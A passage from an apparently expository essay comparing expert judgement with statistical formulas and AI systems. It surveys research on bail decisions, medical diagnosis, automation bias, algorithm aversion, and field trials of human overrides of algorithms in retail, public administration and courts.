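The second column of figures in the table helps explain where the judges go wrong. To imitate a judge, a researcher fits a formula to the judge's predictions, without using the outcomes, and then uses the formula to predict in the judge's place. In all five studies the imitations were more accurate on average than the judges. They follow roughly the judge's policy but apply it the same way every time, whereas a person might give the same test score more weight on Monday than on Thursday. Dawes warns that this result doesn't show the judges' policies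 were good, since formulas with random weights did about as well.

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe measuring this sort of inconsistency at an insurance company. Underwriters independently set premiums for the same five invented customers. Two underwriters' premiums for the same customer typically differed by 55%, about five times as much as most of the underwriters and their executives had expected. This test doesn't require knowing any outcomes, because two premiums that far apart for one customer can't both be right.

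Courts show similar differences. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 bail rulings by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In matched cases, a magistrate made the same ruling as before 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. One pair of magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger. Some of these differences may reflect facts missing from the court's data, but that is unlikely to explain why two magistrates would treat young people so differently.

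People also give too much weight to vivid facts. Dawes cites experiments in which single memorable cases influenced people more than statistics that were much better evidence. Critics of a formula can usually remember someone it would have misjudged, such as an acquaintance who earned an advanced degree despite an unpromising test score. They are less likely to remember the cases in which they made an exception to the formula and were wrong.

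Comparing predictions with outcomes would correct this, but experts rarely find out how all their predictions turned out, and their own actions affect some of the results. A waiter who decides that a table will tip badly may serve it carelessly, get a small tip and conclude that he was right. Admissions officers may take a student's success as proof of their judgement when the course caused much of it. Dawes suggests that clinicians write down their predictions in advance, so that they can't forget the misses.

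### Broken legs

Grove and Meehl argue that group statistics should guide decisions about individuals, although experts often object that they are dealing with one person and not a group. They give the example of someone forced to play Russian roulette once, who can choose a six-chambered revolver with one live round or one with five. He will choose the gun with one round, even though he is unique and will never play again. Deciding which group a person belongs to can be difficult. A 75-year-old man's chance of dying within a year changes when we add that he has a heart defect, and again when we add that he walks five miles a day. This is a reason to choose the group carefully, which an expert also has to do.

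Meehl himself gave a better argument for overriding a formula. Suppose an equation gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. If the researcher then learns that he broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast, the 84% is no longer believable. Each such fact is too rare to be worth including in a formula, but there are many kinds, so together they could affect a fair number of cases.

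Grove and Meehl answer that if experts were right in most of their disagreements with the formula, they would be more accurate than it overall, and the studies show that they usually aren't. They conclude that experts who think they have spotted a broken leg tend to be wrong. The studies support a slightly weaker conclusion. In the 64 studies where the formula was more accurate, q must have been below 50%, but in the 64 ties it was close to 50%, which can be enough to justify an override when one kind of error is worse than the other.

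The average also hides differences between disagreements. Grove and Meehl acknowledge that an expert who departs from the formula may have noticed a special fact it leaves out (a "broken leg"), or may only have weighed the same facts differently that day. Overrides based on real broken legs could be right most of the time and still have little effect on the average. In 1996 they knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of override, and they considered this one of the most important questions for clinical psychologists to study. If such a study favoured broken-leg overrides, they would tell experts to make them only when the case for doing so is very clear.

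The broken leg is so convincing because anyone can check that Professor X is in a cast, and everyone agrees that people in hip casts don't go to the cinema. A psychiatrist who overrides a formula because a patient seems newly hopeful has neither a fact that anyone can check nor agreement about what it predicts. The house buyer's manager can count the lorries she objects to, but how much they will lower the resale price is itself a forecast.

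The Texas study gives some idea of how often unrecorded facts matter. For each magistrate, Manchanda and colleagues looked for rulings that none of the best simple models of that magistrate's behaviour could reproduce. These made up between 2% and 33% of a magistrate's cases. The researchers read the hearing records and forms for a sample of them, and every one involved a mistake in the data, charges from outside the county, or details that the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked. So these magistrates seem to have had reasons for their odd rulings. The researchers didn't test whether the reasons were good, because they compared rulings with other rulings rather than with what the defendants later did.

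### When intuition is worth trusting

Some psychologists, such as Gary Klein, have a higher opinion of experts. Klein studies intuition in firefighting and intensive care, according to *Strategic decisions*, McKinsey's interview with him and Kahneman, who was better known for documenting people's errors of judgement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein tried to work out where they disagreed, and agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment has to be regular enough to learn from, and the person has to have had a real opportunity to learn, which in practice means making many similar judgements and soon finding out which were right. Feeling confident is not good evidence that either condition holds.

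An intensive-care nurse who worries about a patient often learns within hours whether she was right. A parole board may wait years for an outcome that also depends on jobs, families and luck. The house buyer learns within months the resale prices of the houses she bought but gets no result for those she refused, so she gets much better feedback on the houses she judged worth buying than on the rest.

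These conditions help show whether an expert's intuition has any value, but not whether it is better than a formula. A good model is also easiest to build in a regular environment with plenty of prompt feedback. Experts have the greatest advantage where they meet the conditions and the model can't, usually because the data don't include cues they have learned, such as the look of a patient's skin.

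### New York bail and selective labels

Selective labels also make it harder to compare judges with a model, because the records don't show whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court if released.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a partial way around this with records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model to predict from a defendant's age, charges and criminal record whether he would fail to appear in court, the only risk that New York law told judges to consider when setting bail. Outcomes were missing only for defendants who had been jailed, so when the model recommended jailing someone whom a judge had released, they could check whether he had appeared in court.

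Some judges release many more defendants than others, and cases reach them more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar people. Suppose that out of every 100 defendants the lenient judges release 90, of whom 18 fail to appear, and the strict judges release 80, of whom 15 fail to appear. The researchers start with the 90 and have the model jail the ten it considers riskiest. If five of those ten had in fact failed to appear, 80 defendants remain free and 13 of them fail to appear, compared with 15 for the strict judges. The model has done better at the same release rate, and nobody had to guess an outcome. (These figures are invented, but the steps are those of the study.)

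This comparison shows who is better at choosing which *additional* people to jail. It doesn't show that the model could replace judges, because the lenient judges had already picked the first ten, perhaps using things they saw in court. To estimate the results if the model made every decision, the researchers had to fill in the missing outcomes, mainly by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. On that basis, the model could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. Manchanda and colleagues cite the study as showing that racial disparities could fall at the same time.

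But if judges jail people for good reasons that aren't on file, the jailed defendants are riskier than they look, and releasing them would go worse than the simulation predicts. The researchers checked how much their results depended on this and still found gains. The figures are best read as estimates of what a model could achieve if everyone followed it, and no court has tested them by experiment.

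### Doctors and current AI systems

Modern AI systems can beat doctors by much more than the old formulas did, at least on written cases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which doctors and AI systems had to ask questions and order tests before naming the disease. A system that Microsoft had built around o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, was right in about 80% of cases, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20%. The test exaggerates how badly doctors do at work, because the journal chooses unusual cases and the doctors were generalists who weren't allowed to look anything up or consult a colleague. The researchers also worked at Microsoft, which had a commercial interest in the result. But o3 is well behind the systems available in 2026.

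Results with ordinary clinical material are less one-sided. Campagner and colleagues reanalysed readings by endoscopists who, on their own, were slightly more accurate than a real AI tool. In other studies in that review, the AI that outperformed clinicians was simulated.

The old pattern therefore seems to hold when everything relevant is in the file, and less reliably when the doctor has to look at something. Dawes's formulas needed people to choose and record the variables, which is where he thought experts excelled. A language model can now read the notes and pick out what matters by itself, so experts increasingly need to know something that isn't in the notes to add anything.

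### What old cases can't settle

Every study of this kind needs an agreed outcome to score against, but in many disputes people disagree about what they want. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their ammunition with hollow-point bullets, and civil liberties groups objected that these caused far worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts to argue for particular bullets. As Dawes recounts, the researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve. The policymakers gave three criteria: stopping someone from shooting back, avoiding serious injury, and avoiding harm to bystanders. The ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the criteria equally. This method selected a bullet that was more effective and less harmful than the one in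 use, and the city council accepted it.

Dawes presents this as another success for equal weights, but here the weights set how much each criterion mattered. Later ratings of students can show whether equal weights predict well, but no later event could show that stopping an attacker matters exactly as much as sparing a bystander. The injury and bystander ratings were also almost perfectly correlated, so weighting all three criteria equally counted much the same harm twice. The procedure worked because it separated predicting the bullets' effects from deciding how much those effects mattered, and because one bullet happened to improve on the old one in every respect.

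Another limit is that a formula's accuracy is measured in one place and time, and may be lower in others. Grove and Meehl think clinicians worry too much about this. They argue that a formula that was 20% more accurate than clinicians elsewhere would still be more accurate after losing half of that advantage, and that a clerk can check by counting hits and misses over a few hundred local cases. But the sepsis alert that did so badly in outside checks suggests that the loss can be much larger, so a hospital should do this count before it relies on the formula.

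Finally, in most of these comparisons nobody acted on the formula's predictions. Once an organisation starts using a formula, applicants learn which scores count, and staff decide how much notice to take of it. Dawes knew of only four universities that used a formula to select applicants, and all four used it just for a first cut and left the final choice to people. Staff at a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because, they said, it made obvious errors, although no human judge was known to have beaten it.

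## Experiments on people who review AI advice

In experiments, people helped by an AI system usually do better than people working alone. On average, though, they do worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found both by combining 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images.

Hedges' g measures each difference as the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If people average 60 on a test, with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.5 is a gain of five points. People with AI outscored people alone by a g of 0.53. In the 171 comparisons from experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored a g of 0.35 below whichever was better, the person alone or the AI alone. The comparison with people alone is relevant to a hospital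 that is legally required to keep a doctor in charge, while the comparison with the better of the two is relevant to an organisation that is free to use the person, the AI or both together.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had already found much the same pattern in 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 (*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, 2024).

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
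|---|---|---|
| AI in the experiments | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| People with AI compared with people alone (g) | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI compared with the better of the two alone (g) | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% confidence interval for the second comparison | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |
| Effect sizes behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

The two reviews have almost no studies in common, so the second is close to an independent replication. Their confidence intervals overlap, so the figures don't show that the losses have grown. The 2024 figures are the better guide to tools such as bail scores because the 2026 review left out simple predictive models and rule-based aids.

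In the 2024 data, the result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were more accurate than the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, the pair did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One team in the review used the same experimental design for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. At classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If that is right, reviewers will find it harder to add anything as AI improves, because they will more often be the weaker partner.

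The kind of task mattered too. Pairs showed a loss when they chose between fixed options (g = −0.27) and an apparent gain when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), though the gain could be chance. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after the AI gave its input. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the job. The 2026 review included more experiments of this kind, and they had better results on both comparisons. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such features one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

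The average of −0.35 is also a poor forecast for any particular hospital or company. About 94% of the variation in results reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling chance, and the review puts speed, accuracy and creative quality on a single scale. Removing eight outliers from the 54 experiments shrank the shortfall to 0.20.

AI agents did nearly all the work of the 2026 review. They screened 15,495 records, read 2,403 papers that looked suitable and extracted the figures from the 420 that qualified. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an AI system from a different developer rechecked another 30. The second system agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions after a full reading. It found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes, which suggests the extracted figures are reliable, but the samples are small and the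 two AI systems could miss the same things.

### Trusting too much and too little

Research on automation bias grew out of aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, and half of them had the computer. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better. Those who had it missed problems that it failed to flag (errors of omission) and followed its wrong advice even though their instruments contradicted it (errors of commission). A NASA report from this line of research, *Automation*, adds that such an aid modestly improved performance on events where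 it made no error.

Later experiments found the opposite error, in which people reject an algorithm that outperforms a human. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people chose between a statistical algorithm and a human forecaster. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were especially reluctant to use it, even if they had watched it beat the human, because they lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. Letting people make these changes makes them more willing to use a model, but it doesn't help them tell when the model is wrong.

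Radiologists have both relied too much on AI advice and given it too little weight. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In another experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with a real AI model that was more accurate than 78% of them on one measure. According to a conference report, *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, the model's help did not improve their performance on average, because they gave its output too little weight.

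These results are less contradictory than they look. Suppose a radiologist sides with an AI in 60% of their disagreements, whether or not it is right. She will accept 60% of its mistakes, which looks like automation bias, and reject 40% of its good corrections, which looks like algorithm aversion. An experimenter who plants a lot of wrong advice will mostly see automation bias, while one who uses an excellent model will mostly see algorithm aversion. Urging her to trust the AI more, or less, would reduce one error and increase the other. To reduce both, she would have to be able to tell good advice from bad.

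### Whether experts notice that the AI is wrong

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this ability in 48 participants, whom they call physicians although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice presented as coming from an AI system that was 96% accurate. The researchers had written the advice so that it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

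Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The advice in the last block was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants still followed the advice 42% of the time. They did worse than the AI while it was working well. Once it deteriorated, they did better than the AI but worse than participants did unaided. Only six of the 48 reported unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes.

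Following the advice made sense at first. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the doctor will be right only 11% of the time. But she should expect to disagree with the AI on only 27% of recordings, compared with 75% if it is always wrong. Participants got no feedback on which answers were correct, so this rise in disagreement was one of their few clues. Many seem to have taken it as a sign that they were doing badly. Half of the participants gave an answer before they saw the advice, and their confidence in these first answers declined, although their accuracy did not.

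Doctors may miss an AI's mistakes even when they can see whether their patients recover. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had 223 physicians decide whether to give an unproven drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as not very sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

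In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but their ratings averaged 70 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0. The physicians gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 respectively.

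In the first experiment, the physicians' own treatment choices helped to hide the mistake. If a physician treats 89% of one group and 56% of the other, about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second will recover, so the labels will seem to predict recovery. To avoid being misled, she has to compare treated patients in one group only with treated patients in the other. In the second experiment, both groups recovered at the same rate no matter whom the physicians treated, but the physicians still believed the labels.

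Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and probably assumed somebody had validated the system. A doctor who thinks a classification rests on thousands of patients shouldn't abandon it after sixty. This is a weaker excuse for rating a useless drug at 68, since the physicians had been told its effectiveness was unproven. The experiments also don't show that the AI label made any difference. The researchers had earlier found the same pattern among internet users without describing the classification as AI-based, so any official-looking classification may have the same effect.

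*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) isolated the effect of telling people that advice came from an algorithm. In the experiment, 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10 and were told, at random, that the mark came from a colleague or from an algorithm. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark, which was 8 for some exercises and 2 for others. When the fair mark was 8, teachers' own marks were off by an average of 1.4 points if the 5 was attributed to a colleague and 1.6 if it was attributed to an algorithm. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics and location, the estimated difference was 0.3 points, or 22%. When the fair mark was 2, teachers were off by an average of 1.9 points with the colleague's mark and 1.8 with the algorithm's, a difference that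 could easily be chance.

So the AI label made experts worse at catching errors only when the mark was too harsh. Even then, the effect was small compared with the 1.4 points by which teachers missed the fair mark when checking a colleague's marking. The reason is still unclear. Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to teachers' belief in the algorithm's ability, but teachers rated its ability below the colleague's for harsh and lenient marks alike, and they gave these ratings after grading. Algorithm aversion can't explain the result either, because teachers let more of the algorithm's harsh errors stand despite rating it lower.

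### Judging first, explanations, confidence and feedback

A common recommendation is that people form their own view before they see the AI's. An experiment in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* supports this. Laypeople and physicians both deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first, and physicians deferred especially strongly when they first read a language model's explanation. However, deferring less improves decisions only when the AI is wrong.

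In the heart-sound experiment, judging first didn't help. In the last block, when the advice was always wrong, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. With only 24 people in each group, the gap could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm. The recordings in the last block also had mismatched sound and pictures, and Schlicker and colleagues can't fully separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the bad advice. But before seeing the advice, the participants who judged first were about as accurate on these recordings as they had been in earlier blocks. Their accuracy fell only after they saw the advice, when some gave up correct answers, so judging first does little to protect people who then assume that the machine knows better.

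Explanations are supposed to help a reviewer spot bad reasoning. They made no significant difference in the 2024 review, but in the 2026 review they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that the value of explanations seemed to depend on feedback. When experiments gave participants explanations but never told them the right answers, the person and AI together scored 0.31 below the better of the two alone, compared with 0.30 above when experiments gave both. This is plausible, because a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer as convincing as a right one until the reader has seen how often such explanations are correct. But the positive figure comes from only 24 effect sizes, and its credible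 interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

Displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference in the 2024 review either. The experiment with 227 radiologists may explain why. AI advice helped most when the AI was confident and the radiologist was not. Uncertain advice made radiologists perform worse, so they might have done better without seeing it. Pranav Rajpurkar, who presented the results, proposed that AI read the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to clinicians, who would see its advice only when they were unsure.

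Berger and colleagues argue that researchers have underestimated what people and AI can do together, because most experiments give participants no chance to learn. The typical study in their reanalysis had one session of about 30 cases, without practice or feedback. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants found out the right answers. People working with AI scored 0.12 above the better of the two alone when they got feedback, and 0.17 below when they didn't. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence that feedback makes a difference is tentative. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that provided it may have done better for some other reason.

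The physicians who treated the fictitious patients still believed the labels after getting feedback on all 60 decisions, but their feedback was less informative than in the ten papers with feedback, where participants learned the correct response after each case. Each physician saw only the outcome of the treatment she had chosen, and even in the first experiment 30% of treated patients failed to recover. Berger and colleagues expect noisy or delayed feedback to help much less, which matches Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition. Organisations, like the house buyer, often get noisy or delayed feedback.

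Even good feedback may teach people only part of what they need to know. In the three studies with case-by-case results available, participants learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. That would bring them closer to the AI's accuracy. The condition for complementarity that Campagner and colleagues proved implies that, to do better than the AI, they would also have to learn which kinds of case it gets wrong.

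### What laboratory tasks leave out

The Greek teachers' decisions didn't affect anyone's grade, and each completed survey earned 50 cents for charity. With a real patient or student, people might check more carefully, but they might also be tired or hurried, and less willing to contradict a system their employer has bought. *Automation Bias*, a study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that making some pilots accountable for their performance in simulated flights had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

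The experiments also provide little evidence about people who have used the same system for years, because all the participants were using the AI for the first time. Some had long experience of the job, which reduced but didn't eliminate the harm from wrong suggestions among radiologists reading mammograms, and made no difference in the heart-sound experiment. A doctor who has worked with a tool for three years may know which patients it tends to be wrong about, or may have stopped checking it and lost some of her own skill.

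Researchers usually give every participant the same prepared images or recordings, but at work the operator often produces the data that the model analyses. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, and on average its advice did not change the accuracy of biopsy recommendations, which stayed at about 69%. These percentages are very rough because there were only five patients. Still, a tool that does well on a hospital's archive of good images may do worse on those its staff take when they are busy.

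The most important thing these experiments leave out is private information. Participants in the heart-sound, recovery and grading experiments had no background knowledge of the case that could justify an override. They could differ from the AI only in how well they read the same evidence, so the experiments can't show what happens when an operator knows something the AI doesn't, such as that a street has filled with lorries. Cardiologists in a study by Mahdavi et al. (2026) attributed their disagreements with an AI tool mainly to its inability to consider patients' histories and other illnesses. Some of the Greek teachers objected to AI grading on similar grounds, and one asked whether it could know that a student had been absent through illness. Experiments that leave out such facts can't show whether they justify an override or only make it feel justified.

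## Overrides in shops, public agencies and courts

Employees often have private information, and their employer can measure the results of their decisions. But the employer can't judge an override by its result alone. Suppose a shop's software recommends dropping a slow-selling water pump, the buyer keeps it, and it earns $300 over the next year. The override was good only if the pump's replacement would have earned less, and the shop can't observe what the replacement would have earned.

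Researchers have three main ways around this problem. They can randomize whether an override takes effect, so that a company follows its staff in some places and its model in others. They can block only certain overrides, such as those that a forecast marks as likely to lose money, and check whether results improve. Where they can't experiment, they can compare decision-makers who receive similar cases, as economists have done with judges. All three methods measure the overrides people make with their current training and incentives, so a poor result doesn't prove that people have nothing to add.

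### Buyers of car parts

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, ran a randomized experiment at an American retailer of replacement car parts. A car model has about 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model, and the industry sells through its stock only about once a year, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*. Drivers whose cars have broken down won't wait for an order, so a shop without the right part loses the sale.

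The retailer built a tool to identify products that weren't worth their shelf space. It used local car registrations, the weather and past sales to forecast demand for each product in each shop, and flagged the weakest for removal. The company's buyers rejected more than half of its choices. To find out whether the buyers had useful knowledge or were just stubborn, the retailer followed their overrides in some shops and ignored them in others chosen at random. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

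Shops that followed the buyers' overrides were 5.77% less profitable. The overrides raised profit by more than 23% on products new to the market, but lowered it on mature and declining products, which make up the vast majority of car parts.

The buyers' advantage with new parts probably comes from their contacts with manufacturers. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through a dealership, which buys them from manufacturers such as Bosch. The retailer therefore has no sales history for a new part, but the manufacturer knows how well it is selling, and the retailer's buyers often talk to manufacturers. Kesavan and Kushwaha learned about these conversations from interviews, and the trial didn't test whether the conversations caused the gain. The tool also has the least data when a part is new, so a buyer without inside information might have beaten it too.

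Although overrides reduced profit overall, those on new products were worth keeping. Suppose new products brought in 10% of the retailer's profit (an invented share). If overrides raised profit by 23% on those products and cut it by 9% on the rest, total profit would fall by 5.8%, about what the trial found. Allowing overrides only on new products would have raised total profit by 2.3%. The retailer could easily apply such a rule by checking how long a product has been on the market, without asking a buyer how confident she feels.

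### Prices at Zalando and Zara

Algorithms set most prices at Zalando, one of Europe's largest online retailers, but staff can override them. *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing* describes two experiments there on more than 700,000 products. In one, Zalando used a forecast of profit margins to identify products on which overrides were likely to do badly, and blocked them. Profits rose significantly. Staff often gave the same discount in every market, a weakness the algorithm could avoid by adjusting the discount for each.

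In the other experiment, Zalando blocked all overrides across its whole range. Revenue fell, but profit did not change significantly. Further analysis showed that the overrides with good forecasts had been adding to profit.

These results make sense if good and bad overrides roughly cancel out. Suppose 50 overrides gain €1,000 each and another 50 lose €1,000 each. Blocking all of them leaves profit unchanged, while blocking only the bad ones adds €50,000. A manager who had tried only a complete ban might conclude that overrides make no difference.

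A company that blocks only some overrides has to predict which ones will do badly. If it relies on its own data, it may underrate an override based on a fact missing from those data. Zalando may have blocked some overrides of this kind, but too few to outweigh the bad ones it blocked, since profits rose. The fall in revenue under the complete ban is harder to judge, because a company that wants to win customers may accept lower margins in return for more sales.

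In 2008, the Spanish clothing chain Zara tested software for setting clearance prices and found that it raised revenue by almost 6%. When the company introduced it more widely in 2010, managers often ignored it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, used records from seven clearance campaigns to find out why. They also mention a consumer electronics company whose experts were still overriding a stock-control system more than 80% of the time after a year.

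A Zara clearance campaign usually lasts 10 to 12 weeks, and one manager in each country decides the markdowns, usually every week. Before the software arrived, these managers watched how soon stock would run out and merged price categories to have fewer prices to set, and they continued to do so afterwards. In countries where Zara owned the shops, the probability that a manager would depart from the recommended price rose by 2.3% for each extra week the stock would last and by 6.8% for each extra price to set. Revenue was the goal for both the managers and the software, but managers noticed unsold stock more readily. Franchise managers, by contrast, showed a weak tendency to follow the software more when they had more prices to set.

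Zara then showed managers on screen the revenue measure that the software was maximising. This alone made no significant difference to how often they followed its recommendations. When Zara added a reference point so that managers could tell whether a figure was good, franchise managers followed the recommendations 9.5 percentage points more often, up from 46.4%.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied why managers departed from the recommendations, so their figures don't show how often the managers were right. But a manager with 20 prices to set is unlikely to know more about any one of them than a manager with 10. If overrides become more common as the workload grows, the extra ones are probably noise.

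### Assigning cases in Peru

Managers at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, OEFA, seem to have assigned cases better than an algorithm did. The agency's legal analysts prepare cases against companies suspected of breaking environmental rules, and a case lapses if the agency misses the legal deadline. In 2023 the agency had a large backlog. Managers had always chosen which analyst got which case. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) compared their choices with an algorithm's, using 1,405 cases and 95 analysts.

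The algorithm treated the job as a knapsack problem, choosing the most valuable set of cases that would fit into each analyst's working time. It used each case's complexity, deadline and expected processing time to draw up a list for every analyst. The agency then erased the lists for a randomly chosen control group of analysts and asked managers to reassign those cases within that group. The managers and the algorithm therefore had similar cases to assign.

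By the end of December, analysts had finished 44% of the cases that managers assigned and 38% of those that the algorithm assigned. After adjusting for sector and for case and analyst characteristics, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that the algorithm reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. This evidence is fairly weak, because a test that reshuffled the analysts between groups gave a p-value of 0.07, and the difference is not statistically significant without the adjustments for cases and analysts. Among finished cases, fines and appeals were about the same in both groups.

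The managers' private information about their staff came from working with them. They had some idea of which analysts wrote well, knew a particular industry or were reliable under time pressure, none of which was in the data. The agency was also hiring dozens of temporary analysts to clear the backlog. When it ran the algorithm in June, it had not yet hired 34 of the people who would receive the lists, so the algorithm could not account for their individual strengths.

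Managers tended to give complex cases to experienced analysts. In the managers' group, a case was 15 percentage points more likely to be complex if the analyst had above-average experience, compared with 3 points in the algorithm's group. The algorithm's shortfall seemed to come mainly from complex cases, but that result is only weakly significant, and a separate check found no significant difference between complex and simple cases.

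The agency's personnel records included each analyst's years of experience, so a better algorithm could have used them. Part of the managers' advantage therefore came from information that the designers had left out, not from knowledge that only a person could have. The trial may also overstate that advantage. The managers had fewer analysts to consider than usual, which left more time for each. Before the work began, the agency had also dropped 7 of the 46 lists in the managers' group but only 2 of the 58 in the algorithm's.

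The same software also suggested completion dates, which the agency displayed for a random selection of cases. Displaying the dates raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points, mostly in the managers' group. So the software may have helped analysts schedule their work, even though it was worse than the managers at assigning it.

### Judges who override a risk score

Few courts would let researchers decide at random whether to follow a judge's decision, so *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, using 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. By law, judges could consider only the risk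 that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, which gives researchers an agreed outcome to measure.

A judge may override the algorithm because she disagrees about who is risky, or because she wants to release more people than its designers did. To isolate disagreements about risk, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated the misconduct rate if the court had instead released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who was more lenient than the algorithm but ranked defendants in the same order would release the same people as the algorithm in this comparison, so the misconduct rates would match.

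Selective labels complicate this comparison, because judges had jailed some of the low-scoring defendants. To solve the problem, the researchers relied on cases being assigned more or less at random to the judges on a given shift. For example, one judge might release 80% of low-scoring defendants, another 90% and another 98%. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants she released, then extended a line through the points to a 100% release rate. The value there is the misconduct rate to expect if all the low-scoring defendants went free.

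Kleinberg's simulation of New York bail assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. This method instead assumes that the line continues in the same direction beyond the most lenient judges. When the researchers dropped this assumption and used best and worst cases for the remaining defendants, they still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

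Their main estimate is that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The 2025 journal version also gives the 90% figure. On average, the judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's decisions would have at the same release rates. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing whom to jail at random, although this figure is less certain.

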